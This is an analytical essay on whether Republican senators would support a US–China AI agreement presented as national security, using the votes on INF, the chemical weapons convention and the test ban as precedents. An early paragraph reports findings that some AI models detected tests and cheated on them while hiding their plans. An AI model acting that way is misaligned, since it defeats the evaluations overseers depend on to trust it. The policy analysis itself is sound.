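# Would Republicans Support a US–China AI Agreement Presented as National Security?

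## The proposed agreement and whose support it would need

In an agreement on advanced AI, the United States and China would make promises about how they build, test or use the most capable AI systems. In 2026 President Donald Trump and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping reached two modest understandings, one on warning each other of AI incidents and one on keeping people in charge of military decisions. Anything stronger would probably need support from Republicans in Congress, many of whom are wary of promises from Beijing. The INF Treaty is a precedent for winning over such skeptics. Most Republican senators voted in 1988 for the treaty, under which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up a whole class of nuclear missiles and admitted each other's inspectors. Could an AI agreement win Republican support in the same way if it bound both sides and let each check on the other, and if leaders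 presented it as making Americans safer?

The agreement would mostly concern frontier models, meaning the most capable AI models built so far and those close to them. Companies train them on very large numbers of specialised chips in data centres, and the processing power this takes is called compute. Loss of control is the danger people most often cite as a reason for two rivals to cooperate. It means that AI systems act against the wishes of the people responsible for them, and those people cannot reliably stop or correct them.

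The likelihood of loss of control is disputed. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, capabilities that could undermine human control improved in test environments during the year before its publication in February. Some models could tell a test from real use, and some learned to cheat on tests while hiding their plans to do so. But the report judged the evidence still insufficient to determine whether and how such behaviour would grow into a real loss of control. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review from October, is more skeptical. It rates the scenarios as weakly plausible and treats that as grounds for continued monitoring. So a politician who wants to call loss of control a security threat can cite some evidence, though it is less concrete than a photograph of a missile.

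It makes sense to start with the United States and China because they do nearly all frontier AI development. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, a data page from a research organisation that tracks the field, shows the two far ahead of other countries. They also account for almost all the estimated compute used to train frontier models as of August 2026, according to a chart that the writer Dror Poleg built from Epoch AI's database of notable models. The chart covers only the models in that database. An agreement between the two countries would cover most frontier development for now, and one without either of them would miss a large part of it.

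### The claim under test

The case for expecting Republican support rests on four premises:

1. Some dangers of AI remain even if America leads.
2. The United States could check whether China was complying.
3. The agreement would bind China as tightly as it bound the United States.
4. Republican senators and voters would follow leaders who presented the deal as security.

A hawk, meaning a politician or voter who favours a hard line and military or economic strength against a rival state, may think that American leadership in AI is all the protection the country needs. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who speaks for the administration on these talks, made a version of that argument in November 2026. He called the lead of American laboratories the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that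 military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That seems reasonable where the danger is a rival using AI on purpose. It is much less obvious where the danger is a Chinese or American laboratory losing control of its own model, since a lead does not prevent such an accident. The premise therefore depends heavily on loss of control and accidents, where the evidence is most contested.

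The usual standard for checking compliance is effective verification, which means the United States would detect a violation large enough to matter in time to respond and deny China the benefit. This is less demanding than catching every breach. Engineers would need to assess whether anyone could meet this standard for AI before senators could judge the question themselves.

Reciprocity, the condition that each side accepts duties and inspections comparable to the other's, is harder to write into an agreement than it looks. Epoch AI estimated that in May 2025 the United States held about three-quarters of the performance of the world's AI chip clusters and China held 15%, a ratio of five to one. If both countries accepted the same ceiling on the compute they may use, it would constrain American companies first, because they have more to give up. If each country instead froze its compute at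 its current level, the United States would keep its lead. That would please Republicans, but China has little reason to accept it. Both arrangements are equal in some sense, so a promise of reciprocity does not settle which one the negotiators would agree to.

Unlike the other premises, the one about followers concerns Republicans rather than AI or China. It could fail even if a deal were safe, verifiable and fair, and it could hold for a bad deal if people trusted the leader promoting it.

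Presenting an agreement "as national security" could also mean either changing how it is described or changing what it obliges people to do, and talk of "framing" often confuses the two. The two governments' versions of the September 2026 understanding differ almost only in description. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes both announcements. The White House text has a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents", while the Chinese State Council text has a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and a channel for "AI incidents". Since that month, the White House has used "super intelligence", or SI, to mean AI in general. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported the White House's statement that both leaders had agreed to use the term, but the Chinese text kept "AI". The duties match, apart from a trivial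 difference over whether the next exchange would take place "by" or "in" November.

Calling a deal a security measure changes only its presentation and requires no concession from China, whereas adding inspectors changes its content and requires China's consent. If Republican support rises when a pollster changes the label but not the obligations, the presentation explains the increase. If support rises only when the question mentions inspections, the pollster has measured support for a deal that negotiators may be unable to get.

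### Four kinds of agreement

A US–China AI agreement could mean anything from a hotline between the two governments to a halt in AI training, and a Republican could reasonably support one and strongly oppose the other.

The mildest form is a contact agreement, in which the parties promise only to talk and to warn each other of incidents. The September understanding is one. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the dialogue would meet by November. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements left open who would staff the incident channel and what would happen after an alert. A contact agreement requires no inspections, so a government could break its promise by keeping quiet about an incident, perhaps without the other ever finding out, but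 the other would have given up very little.

In a use agreement, the parties promise not to use AI for named purposes, such as launching nuclear weapons without a human decision. An example is what Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen in November 2026, as Bessent described it on television the next day. His description leaves the scope unclear. In the AsiaOne report, he first refers to human involvement in "any military decisions that SI makes", and then to "major military actions", which is much narrower. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

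Under a testing agreement, the parties would use common safety tests for frontier models and share some of the results. The two countries have nothing quite like this, and the nearest thing is a plan Bessent set out in New York on 10 November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to "exchange best practices" for testing advanced models before release. Exchanging practices leaves each government free to test as it likes and keep the results to itself. A full testing agreement might, for instance, require laboratories in both countries to run the same test for help with biological weapons and tell the other country's government whether each model passed.

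The most demanding form of agreement is a development limit, which caps, slows or pauses the training of the most capable models. For example, both governments could promise to allow no training run above a stated amount of compute. Such a limit is hypothetical, since the dialogue involves no commitment to slow AI development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026).

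Agreements higher on this scale depend more on the four premises. A contact agreement, such as a hotline, requires little more than the belief that some dangers are shared. A development limit requires all four premises to hold, because if the United States complied while China cheated, it could lose the lead that many Republicans regard as its main protection. Republicans' tolerance of a hotline is therefore weak evidence that they would accept a development limit.

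### President, senators and voters

Support can also come from different people. A Republican president shows it by being willing to sign an agreement, and Republican senators show it by voting for one. Voters have no direct vote on an agreement. They express approval or disapproval mostly to pollsters, and their opinion matters to the extent that politicians think it could help or hurt them at the next election. These groups can easily disagree. The two understandings of 2026 required only a willing president, so they provide very little evidence of what senators would do with a binding text. A senator may vote against something that most Republican voters tell pollsters they like, if the few who dislike it are the ones who turn out in primaries.

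An AI agreement would be of limited use if it ended with Trump's term in January 2029. Support for it therefore has to survive a change of president, and possibly a change in which party finds the agreement convenient. China's negotiators presumably recognize this too, and will offer less for a promise they expect to lapse.

Legal form affects how long an agreement lasts and how many people must approve it. In US law, a treaty is an international agreement that needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators voting. A president can make an executive agreement without that two-thirds vote, sometimes on the president's own authority and sometimes under an ordinary law passed by a majority in both houses of Congress. A political commitment is a promise between governments without legal force, and both understandings of 2026 look like examples. A president cannot always choose the easiest form,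 because the Arms Control and Disarmament Act of 1961 bars militarily significant limits on American forces or armaments unless they are made by treaty or Congress authorises them by law. The act would plausibly cover a limit on military AI, but it is less clear that it would cover a cap on training commercial models. A treaty is not necessarily permanent either. In December 1978 Jimmy Carter gave notice, without asking the Senate, that the United States would end its defence treaty with Taiwan. The Republican senator Barry Goldwater sued, and a year later the Supreme Court ordered the case dismissed. A treaty does create a public record of the senators who voted for it, which may make it more awkward for their party to abandon.

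### The Senate arithmetic

If all 100 senators vote, a treaty needs 67 votes. Republicans hold 53 seats and the Democratic caucus holds 47 until the new Congress convenes in January 2027 (Stanton and Bickerton, 2026, *Midterms map shows Senate before and after*). Even if all 47 members of the Democratic caucus vote yes, the treaty needs 20 Republicans, or about 38% of those in the Senate.

The midterm elections of 3 November 2026 reduced the number of Republicans a treaty would need to 11, exactly a quarter of the 44 in the new Senate. By the next morning Democrats had gained seven seats, for a total of 54, and they later won the two races that were still too close to call, in Mississippi and Alaska. ABC News' *Democrat Colom flips Mississippi Senate seat* (2026) reported Scott Colom's win in Mississippi on 11 November. Hanson (2026), in *Mary Peltola wins Alaska Senate election in final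 Democratic flip*, reported Mary Peltola's victory over the Republican Dan Sullivan. Alaska certified her win on 23 November with a margin of 12,521 votes, according to Gooding (2026), in *Mary Peltola's Alaska senate election result Is certified*. These wins give the Democratic caucus 56 members in the new Senate, including two independents.

More generally, if *n* senators vote and *D* Democrats vote yes, the treaty needs

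⌈2*n*/3⌉ − *D*

A treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the senators present. In a Senate with 44 Republicans, if all 100 senators vote and the other 56 support the treaty, it needs 11 Republican votes to reach 67. If ten Republicans who dislike the treaty stay away, 90 senators vote, the threshold falls to 60, and four Republican votes are enough. When everyone attends, 34 votes defeat a treaty, so opponents could lose ten of the 44 Republicans and still block it.

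The requirement of 11 Republican votes assumes that every Democrat votes yes, which is optimistic. Stevenson notes in *Democrats Have 56 Senate Seats. Is That Enough?* that several of the new Democrats represent states that normally favour Republicans, and that John Fetterman of Pennsylvania has repeatedly crossed party lines. Some Democrats might also be reluctant to give Trump a diplomatic success, or might find his deal too weak. Each Democrat who votes no has to be replaced by a Republican, so five defections would raise the requirement to 16.

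Susan Collins of Maine, whom Stanton and Bickerton identify as the only Republican senator from a state that Kamala Harris carried in 2024, also lost her seat in the election. All 44 remaining Republican senators represent states that Trump won. Fewer Republican votes are now needed, but the senators who might have been easiest to persuade may be among those who have gone. Their absence might not matter much if Trump himself asked for the votes. But Philip Wallach of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative research institute, told Stevenson that Trump was "at sort of his weakest point of either of his two terms", and the premise that Republicans follow their leaders is less reliable when the leader is weak.

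An executive agreement based on an ordinary law would be easier to pass than a treaty. Ending debate in the Senate normally takes 60 votes, which means four Republicans if the Democrats hold together, and the bill then needs only a simple majority. Democrats will also control the House, by 259 seats to 176 on NBC's estimate, and a president who had negotiated the agreement would presumably sign the law. The political scientist Sarah Binder, speaking about legislation in general, told Stevenson that few senators sit near the ideological centre, so a bill that moved far enough to win four Republicans might attract a dozen or more. A dozen would be one more than a treaty needs, provided that the changes made to win them did not lose the support of Democrats or China.

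## How Republican senators came to approve arms control, 1987 to 1997

An AI treaty would need 11 Republican votes in the new Senate, which is few by the standards of the late Cold War. At least 40 of the 46 Republican senators voted for the INF Treaty in 1988. In 1997, 29 of 55 voted for a worldwide ban on chemical weapons, which Bill Clinton, a Democrat, had submitted to the Senate. Between those votes, President George H. W. Bush gave up thousands of short-range nuclear weapons without seeking the Senate's approval.

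Many of these senators distrusted arms control, and they distrusted Moscow even more. The Senate never voted on SALT II, the treaty on long-range weapons that Jimmy Carter signed in 1979. In the 1980s the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of breaking an earlier treaty by building a radar near Krasnoyarsk, and the Soviet government eventually admitted the violation.

### The zero option

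In the mid-1970s the Soviet Union began replacing its older medium-range missiles with the SS-20, which was mobile and accurate and carried three warheads. NATO agreed on a response in 1979. It would deploy 464 American cruise missiles and 108 Pershing II ballistic missiles in Western Europe from December 1983, and in the meantime the United States would try to negotiate reductions in such weapons. *INF Treaty*, a summary by the U.S. Department of Defense, lists Washington's requirements for an agreement, including equal limits and rights for both countries and effective verification.

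On 18 November 1981 Reagan offered to cancel the American missiles if the Soviet Union dismantled all its SS-20s and two older types, a proposal that became known as the zero option. In the speech, reprinted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Reagan’s Zero Option* (2013), he put the Soviet force at 1,100 warheads and said that the United States had no comparable missiles. Many people understandably took the offer for propaganda, because it traded weapons NATO had not yet deployed for weapons the Soviet Union already had in the field. Soviet negotiators opposed any American deployment and proposed a ceiling of 300 missiles and aircraft on each side, with British and French forces counting towards the Western total.

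The Soviet delegation walked out on 23 November 1983, as the first American missiles were arriving. There were no talks on these weapons in 1984, and the deployments went ahead. In January 1985 the two foreign ministers agreed to start talks again. Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader that March, and over the next two and a half years he gave up one condition after another. At Reykjavik in October 1986 he accepted intrusive inspection in principle. In February 1987 he stopped insisting that a deal on these missiles wait for one on long-range weapons and missile defence. In April he raised the possibility of eliminating shorter-range missiles too. Reagan formally proposed that in June, and in July Gorbachev agreed to eliminate both kinds everywhere. The two leaders signed the treaty in Washington on 8 December 1987.

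Conservatives usually credit this outcome to American strength. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the United States deployed its missiles and "the Soviets folded". The dates partly support this account. Moscow agreed to resume negotiations before Gorbachev took office, so a change of leader cannot explain that decision. But the large concessions all came under him, and a different leader might have accepted the American missiles. In *It's Only Easy in Retrospect*, the historian Ronald Granieri warns against interpreting the events in light of their outcome, which few people predicted. The build-up certainly gave Reagan something to trade, but it is harder to say whether it was enough by itself.

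### Unequal cuts and "trust, but verify"

Both countries ended with none of these missiles, but the Soviet Union had far more to destroy. *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty* (Harahan, 1993), the official history by the inspection agency's historian, reports that 1,846 Soviet and 846 American missiles were destroyed. The total of 2,692 matches the one in the government's introduction to the text of the *INF Treaty* (1987). The gap in deployed warheads was wider, with more than 1,500 Soviet to about 400 American, according to Reagan's *Remarks on Signing the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* (1987).

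At the same ceremony Reagan quoted a Russian proverb, "trust, but verify", and Gorbachev complained that Reagan repeated it at every meeting. The proverb was politically useful because a senator could think Gorbachev a liar and still vote for the treaty, provided that American inspectors would catch him if he lied.

To verify compliance, the governments first exchanged lists of every missile, launcher and site. From 1 July 1988, teams of ten inspectors had 60 days to check the lists at 130 sites on the Soviet side and 31 on the American side. Inspectors then watched the missiles being destroyed and visited each base after it closed. They could also visit listed sites at short notice, up to 20 times a year at first. Harahan reports that in the first three years American teams carried out more than 400 inspections and Soviet teams more than 230.

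Another problem was that the SS-25, a long-range missile the treaty allowed, looked like the banned SS-20 from outside, and Soviet workers assembled both in the same plant in Votkinsk. The negotiators agreed to station up to 30 American inspectors at the plant's gates for as long as 13 years. Soviet inspectors kept a similar watch outside a rocket motor plant in Magna, Utah. The Soviets also agreed to open the shelters at SS-25 bases so that American satellites could photograph what was inside.

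Inspectors still had no right to search a warehouse that was missing from the lists. But a hidden missile would have been of limited use, because the treaty also banned flight tests, which satellites and radar can detect, and an army gradually loses confidence in a missile it cannot test. In practice, effective verification meant roughly this combination of limited inspections and a test ban whose violations could be detected.

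Some officials in the Reagan administration had demanded much more. According to an insider's account in The Foreign Service Journal (2012), they pressed for inspections "anywhere, anytime" because they wanted no agreement and expected Moscow to refuse. Under such terms, Soviet inspectors could also have looked around the White House basement or commercial laboratories. The account comes from the side that wanted a deal, and it may be unfair to officials who sincerely thought the narrower inspections too weak. Still, it is often hard to tell whether people calling for stricter verification want a better agreement or none at all. Laboratories would also be the main places to inspect under an AI agreement, so reciprocal inspections would let Chinese inspectors into American laboratories, a problem the INF negotiators were able to avoid.

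### The revolt on the right

In the week before the signing, conservative activists turned on Reagan. Howard Phillips of the Conservative Caucus, a lobbying group, called him "a useful idiot for Soviet propaganda". The Los Angeles Times' *Conservatives Hit Reagan on Treaty* reported that Phillips and the fundraiser Richard Viguerie had announced an "Anti-Appeasement Alliance" with about 25 members. Unredacted (2010), a blog about declassified records, describes an advertisement, paid for by the caucus, that likened Reagan to Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister who made concessions to Hitler. Reagan had provoked some of the anger himself. In a television interview the day before the alliance was announced, he said that the treaty's critics were "ignorant of the advances that have been made in verification", and that some of them had accepted deep down that war was inevitable.

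The activists were loud but may not have spoken for many Republicans. The Los Angeles Times' *Arms Pact Sparks Disagreement* noted that neither Viguerie nor Phillips had been among Reagan's steadiest supporters. Viguerie had backed two other candidates for the 1980 Republican nomination, and Phillips had long been one of the harshest critics of Reagan's presidency.

Doubts among elected Republicans threatened the treaty more. Of the six candidates for the party's 1988 presidential nomination, only Vice President Bush endorsed it. Another candidate, Representative Jack Kemp, had argued in a June 1987 paper that Moscow was using arms control to split NATO. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute, published the paper as *INF Arms Control*. Jesse Helms of North Carolina, the senior Republican on the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, correctly objected that the treaty destroyed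 missiles but left their warheads intact. Time reported that officials told his committee the United States had itself insisted on keeping the warheads, to guard against a shortage of fissionable material.

Richard Nixon and his former secretary of state, Henry Kissinger, objected on more strategic grounds. In April 1987 they warned Reagan in a joint article that removing these missiles would be "a profound mistake" unless Moscow also gave up its advantage in conventional forces. They thought Western Europe would be exposed to a larger Soviet army without the missiles. Their objection had little to do with cheating, so even perfect inspections would not have answered it.

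Yet both men wanted the Senate to approve the treaty once Reagan had signed it. Brent Scowcroft, a former national security adviser who shared their doubts, explained to reporters in November 1987 that rejection would traumatise America's allies and suggest that Washington could not keep an agreement it had negotiated. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Senate Ratification of Arms Treaty Called Vital* (1987), he estimated that 20 to 25 senators were then opposed, well short of the 34 needed to block it. A president's signature can bring over people who would have advised against signing. The argument was strong in 1987 because European governments had taken in the American missiles despite some political damage and now supported removing them. A US–China AI agreement has no obvious equivalent to this pressure from allies.

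### What the Senate added in 1988

Senators could amend the treaty's text or add conditions to the resolution of ratification, the document in which the Senate gives its consent. Amending the text would have sent Reagan back to negotiate with Moscow, so the treaty's supporters called such proposals "killer amendments". Conditions did not change the text and mostly bound the president.

Conservatives tried ten times to amend the treaty's text and failed each time. None of their amendments won more than 26 votes, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Conservatives Rebuffed in Senate as Bid to Amend INF Treaty Text Fails*. The one that won 26, from Malcolm Wallop of Wyoming, addressed the look-alike problem by banning any other missile stage that resembled one from a prohibited missile. Voteview (1988), a database of roll calls, records that senators set it aside by 68 to 26. A Helms amendment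 to delay the treaty until the president had certified the Soviet figures for SS-20s won 13 votes. Another, which would have let either country leave if the other had supplied false data, lost by 89 to 9, according to Voteview. Most senators probably cared about false data, but the treaty already let either side withdraw on six months' notice if its supreme interests were in danger, and a new clause would have reopened the negotiations.

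Many of the changes that succeeded came from senators who supported the treaty. During five months of scrutiny, the Armed Services and Intelligence committees found points that the administration had missed. The Senate delayed its final debate while George Shultz, the secretary of state, went back to Geneva to settle them with his Soviet counterpart. The results included diplomatic notes and an agreed minute, which clarified, among other things, what inspectors could look at. The Senate then required Reagan to get Soviet agreement that these papers had the same force as the treaty. He did so on 28 May 1988, four days before the treaty took effect.

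The most bitter fight was over a condition that had little to do with the Soviet Union. The Reagan administration had reinterpreted the 1972 treaty on missile defence so that it could test new weapons. To stop a president from doing that again, Democrats proposed a condition that held the president to the meaning of the new treaty that he and the Senate shared at the time of the vote. Twenty Republicans supported it. After the vote, Reagan complained to the Senate about the condition in a letter held by the Reagan Library (1988), but he accepted the treaty with it.

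On 27 May 1988 the Senate approved the INF Treaty by 93 votes to 5. Four Republicans voted against it: Helms, Wallop, Gordon Humphrey of New Hampshire and Steve Symms of Idaho. The fifth opponent was a conservative Democrat, Ernest Hollings of South Carolina. The Los Angeles Times' *Senate Approves INF Treaty, 93-5* reports that even optimistic supporters had expected about ten votes against. It also describes a reversal of roles in the last days, when Democrats pushed for a quick vote to suit Reagan and conservative Republicans were willing to let the debate drag on while he met Gorbachev in Moscow.

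No one seems to have polled the senators on why 20 to 25 opponents shrank to five, so the reasons have to be inferred from what happened in between. Bob Dole of Kansas, the Republican leader in the Senate and a candidate for president, had refused to commit himself until he could study the text. By May he was calling it "really America's treaty" and had an invitation to join Reagan in Moscow. The allies' wishes probably mattered to colleagues who thought like Scowcroft. The Foreign Service Journal (2012) adds two explanations from inside the negotiating team. The first is that the negotiators had kept a core group of senators involved throughout. The second is that in an election year Republicans wanted a treaty that could illustrate "peace through strength" and justify the military spending of the Reagan years. The second is more convincing, because negotiators tend to give themselves credit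 and because the electoral motive also explains why Republicans who disliked arms control in general could be pleased with this treaty.

The treaty's limited scope also helped. Alan Cranston, a Democrat who strongly supported the treaty, said that it eliminated only 4% of the two countries' nuclear warheads. A senator could vote for it and leave the rest of the American arsenal as it was.

### The cuts of 1991

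On 27 September 1991, five weeks after a failed coup in Moscow, President Bush announced in a televised speech that the United States would bring home and destroy its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons. It would also stop carrying tactical nuclear weapons on surface ships and attack submarines in normal circumstances. He asked the Soviet Union to take similar steps, and Gorbachev announced comparable cuts on 5 October. Bush and Russian President Boris Yeltsin announced more in January 1992. Koch reports in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992* that the American stockpile fell by half between 1990 and 1994, its largest reduction in so short a time.

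These Presidential Nuclear Initiatives were political commitments rather than a treaty, so no senator had to vote on them. There were no inspections, and the two governments did not even exchange lists. This was partly an American choice. Sokov and Potter point out in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, 1991-1992* that Gorbachev had proposed talks on a legally binding and verifiable treaty, but the United States was not prepared to negotiate one. The two presidents arranged only talks about progress, which the Los Angeles Times' *Leaders Approve Ways to Verify Arms Cutbacks* described as a way for Washington to follow the Soviet cuts.

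Republican administrations insisted on resident inspectors in the 1980s but did without any inspection in 1991, partly because the Soviet state was collapsing. Bush wanted its scattered warheads back in secure storage while Moscow still had a government that could give the order, and a treaty would have taken years. The American weapons were also losing their purpose, since many were meant to stop an invasion by a Soviet-led alliance that had dissolved that summer. The United States would therefore have given up little it still wanted if Moscow cheated.

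UNIDIR (2026), the United Nations institute for disarmament research, uses the initiatives as one of three historical cases in a study of what governments can do when they distrust each other. It finds that unilateral steps are quicker and more flexible than treaties, but usually lack shared monitoring. Sokov and Potter describe the trade-off as one between speed and durability. The initiatives are a precedent for AI commitments that a president can make alone, such as a promise to keep AI out of nuclear launch decisions. They don't show what Republican senators will accept, because Bush never asked for their approval.

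### The chemical weapons vote

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons. It was harder for Republican senators to approve than the INF Treaty because any country could join, international inspectors could visit private chemical plants, and a nerve agent is much easier to hide than a missile. But two Republican administrations had supported it. Bush had presented an American draft in Geneva in 1984 as Reagan's vice president, and his administration signed the convention on 13 January 1993, a week before leaving office. Clinton sent it to the Senate that autumn.

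Republicans won control of the Senate in 1994, and Helms became chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee. He opposed the convention and held it up. The Senate was due to vote on it in September 1996, when Dole was running for president against Clinton. Dole opposed ratifying it without further guarantees, and on the day of the scheduled vote the White House asked to withdraw it. When the Senate took it up again the following April, Helms still argued against it, according to the Congressional Record.

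Clinton had 45 Democrats, so he needed 22 of the 55 Republicans, or 40%. A treaty would need 38% of Republicans in the outgoing Senate of 2026 and 25% in the next one.

His first tool was a long negotiation over the resolution of ratification, which produced 33 proposed conditions. The negotiators, including the administration, agreed on 28 of them. These covered "virtually every issue of interest and concern", Clinton said in a statement reprinted by Disarmament Diplomacy (1997). One kept an existing order on when American troops may use tear gas. Others protected companies and limited the inspectors. Officials would need a warrant to search a plant whose owner refused entry, and no chemical sample could leave the United States for analysis. Conservatives had asked for intrusive inspection of the Soviet Union in the 1980s, but many of the conditions that reassured them about this treaty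 made inspection of the United States less intrusive. Other governments could now claim the same exemptions.

The five remaining conditions would have kept the United States out of the convention until, for example, Russia had ratified it or the president had certified that members' compliance was effectively verifiable. The administration regarded these conditions as fatal. On 24 April the Senate voted to remove all five. According to the Congressional Record, Rod Grams, a Minnesota Republican, had told colleagues that he supported the convention with all 33 conditions. He voted no after the five were removed. But 29 Republicans voted yes even though the Senate had just dropped a demand for effective verification, which suggests that the standard is not an absolute requirement for Republican votes.

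Republicans also won concessions that had nothing to do with the merits of the convention and did not change any country's duties under it. Helms had long wanted to abolish several independent foreign-policy agencies. Days before the vote, Clinton announced a plan to fold two of them, the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency and the US Information Agency, into the State Department, and Helms let the convention go to the floor. The concessions also included a separate vote on the Republicans' own chemical weapons bill.

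The undecided Republicans heard from people they were inclined to believe. The administration had spent months recruiting prominent Republicans, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Senate Approves Treaty To Ban Chemical War*. The day before the vote, Clinton appeared with military leaders and senior politicians, and Dole, who had helped block the convention seven months earlier, endorsed it, citing the new conditions. On the morning of the vote, senators met in closed session for more than two hours to hear intelligence assessments. In a letter to Trent Lott, who had succeeded Dole as Republican leader, Clinton also promised to withdraw the United States if the convention led to the spread of chemical weapons. The Independent credited the letter with winning Lott over.

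Newspapers inferred Lott's motive only from the order of events, and a leader in his position may have wanted a letter mainly as a public reason for a decision he had already made. Either way, his announcement made it easier for others to follow. The Senate approved the convention 74 to 26. All 45 Democrats voted yes, and the Republicans split 29 to 26, according to the National Center for Public Policy Research's *How Each Senator Voted on the Chemical Weapons Treaty* (1997). Susan Collins of Maine, then in her first months as a senator, was one of the 29.

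The timing also helped Clinton, because the convention was due to take effect on 29 April whether or not the United States joined. Staying out would have exposed American chemical companies to trade restrictions and left the country without a say in how the inspections worked. The industry's main trade association lobbied for ratification. Opponents were not persuaded. Thomas Moore of the Heritage Foundation, in *Six Faulty Reasons for Supporting the Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997), complained of "immense pressure" on the Senate's leaders and urged senators to put the country's security first.

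### Which causes were present

The three cases suggest that these votes had at least six causes, though people who cite the votes as a model for AI usually have one or two in mind.

| Candidate cause | INF Treaty, 1988 | Initiatives of 1991 | Chemical Weapons Convention, 1997 |
|---|---|---|---|
| President of the same party | Yes | Yes | No, but Republican presidents negotiated it |
| Prior arms build-up | Yes, from 1983 | Yes, in the 1980s | Partly: the US resumed production in 1987 |
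| Objects that can be counted | Yes | Yes, but no shared count | Declared stocks yes, secret production no |
| Intrusive inspection | Yes | None | Yes, with limits the Senate added |
| Weakening rival | Partly | Yes | No single rival |
| Concessions to skeptics | A few | None needed | Many |

The difference in the first row probably doesn't fully explain why about nine in ten Republicans voted with Reagan and only about half with Clinton, because the Senate approved two nuclear treaties between those votes with little opposition. START I, which cut long-range weapons, passed by 93 to 6 under Bush in 1992. START II, which would have cut them further, passed by 87 to 4 in 1996, when Clinton was president and Republicans controlled the Senate. Since a Democrat could win nearly all the Republicans for a nuclear treaty, the division over chemical weapons probably owed something to the convention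 itself, which had many members, was hard to verify and allowed inspections of private companies. Bush had signed both START II and the convention, so none of these votes shows what Republicans would have done with an agreement that Democrats had negotiated from the start.

Soviet weakness may explain why Gorbachev offered such good terms better than it explains why Republicans accepted them. In May 1988 few senators expected the Soviet Union to collapse within four years, and the treaty's critics described the country as a growing threat. If Republicans simply like good terms, China's strength would not itself stop them from voting for an agreement, but it makes China much less likely to offer such terms.

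Both treaties included inspection, while the initiatives, which the Senate never voted on, did not. We can reasonably infer that Republican senators wanted inspection, but it is less clear how much they needed, given what 29 of them accepted in 1997.

In all three cases the United States gave up relatively little, which the table does not show. Under the INF Treaty, the Soviet Union destroyed more than twice as many missiles as the United States. The weapons Bush withdrew in 1991 had lost most of their purpose. A law Reagan signed in 1985 already required the army to destroy most of its chemical weapons, so the convention the Senate approved in 1997 mainly obliged other countries to do the same. Nixon and Kissinger would have disputed that the missiles in Europe were a small concession, but most Republican senators evidently disagreed with them. Under an AI development limit that set an equal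 ceiling on compute, the United States would have the most to give up, as the Soviet Union did in 1987.

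## Arms control that Republicans rejected or left, 1999 to 2026

In October 1999, only four Republican senators voted for a ban on nuclear tests. Two and a half years earlier, 29 had voted for the ban on chemical weapons. Trent Lott, Richard Lugar and Susan Collins supported the chemical weapons ban but opposed the test ban. The Senate has approved only two major arms control treaties since then, and Republican presidents have taken the United States out of three.

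### The test ban and the Moscow Treaty

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty prohibits all nuclear test explosions, however small, and provides for a worldwide network of sensors and short-notice inspections. By the autumn of 1999, 155 countries had signed it (Kimball, 1999, *How The US Senate Rejected CTBT Ratification*). The Senate rejected it on 13 October by 51 votes to 48, with one Democrat voting "present". The Congressional Record's *Closing Remarks of Debate and Roll Call Vote* (1999) lists four Republicans among the 48 who voted for it: John Chafee, James Jeffords, Gordon Smith of Oregon and Arlen Specter.

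Opponents said Russia could cheat. A country can muffle an underground explosion by setting it off inside a large cavity, and very small tests are hard to tell from mining blasts or minor earthquakes. Shortly before the vote, the American Institute of Physics relayed a Washington Post report that the CIA could not monitor low-level Russian tests precisely enough to ensure compliance. Supporters replied that a test too small to detect would have little military use. Both sides could accept the standard of effective verification and still disagree about the treaty, because they disagreed about how large a violation had to be to matter.

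Opponents also doubted that the United States could always be sure its ageing warheads worked without test explosions, and the treaty had no end date. The country had not tested a weapon since 1992 and was relying on computer simulations and laboratory experiments instead. Six former defence secretaries from Republican administrations wrote to the Senate against the treaty. Better sensors for detecting cheating would not have answered this objection, just as better inspections would not have satisfied Nixon and Kissinger in 1987.

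The vote may make Republicans look more hostile than they were. Lott had called it at short notice, and 62 senators from both parties signed a letter asking for a delay. USIS Washington File's *Senate Rejects Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1999) reported that a compromise to postpone the vote, most likely until 2001, collapsed on the day it was held. John Warner, a Virginia Republican who opposed the treaty as written, had worked for the delay. According to International Information Programs' *Republicans Want Moratorium on Nuclear Testing*, many who opposed this permanent ban said afterwards that the United States should keep its own moratorium on testing, which a president could end at any time, and that the Senate could approve a test ban one day.

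The treaty has still not taken effect, partly because neither the United States nor China has ratified it. Trump's officials repeat the objection that it cannot be verified. In October 2026 the American mission to the United Nations called the norm against testing "an illusion created by an unverifiable treaty". The Arms Control Association, which campaigns for such treaties, also reports in *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026) that the administration has accused China of secretly setting off a 10-ton nuclear explosion in June 2020.

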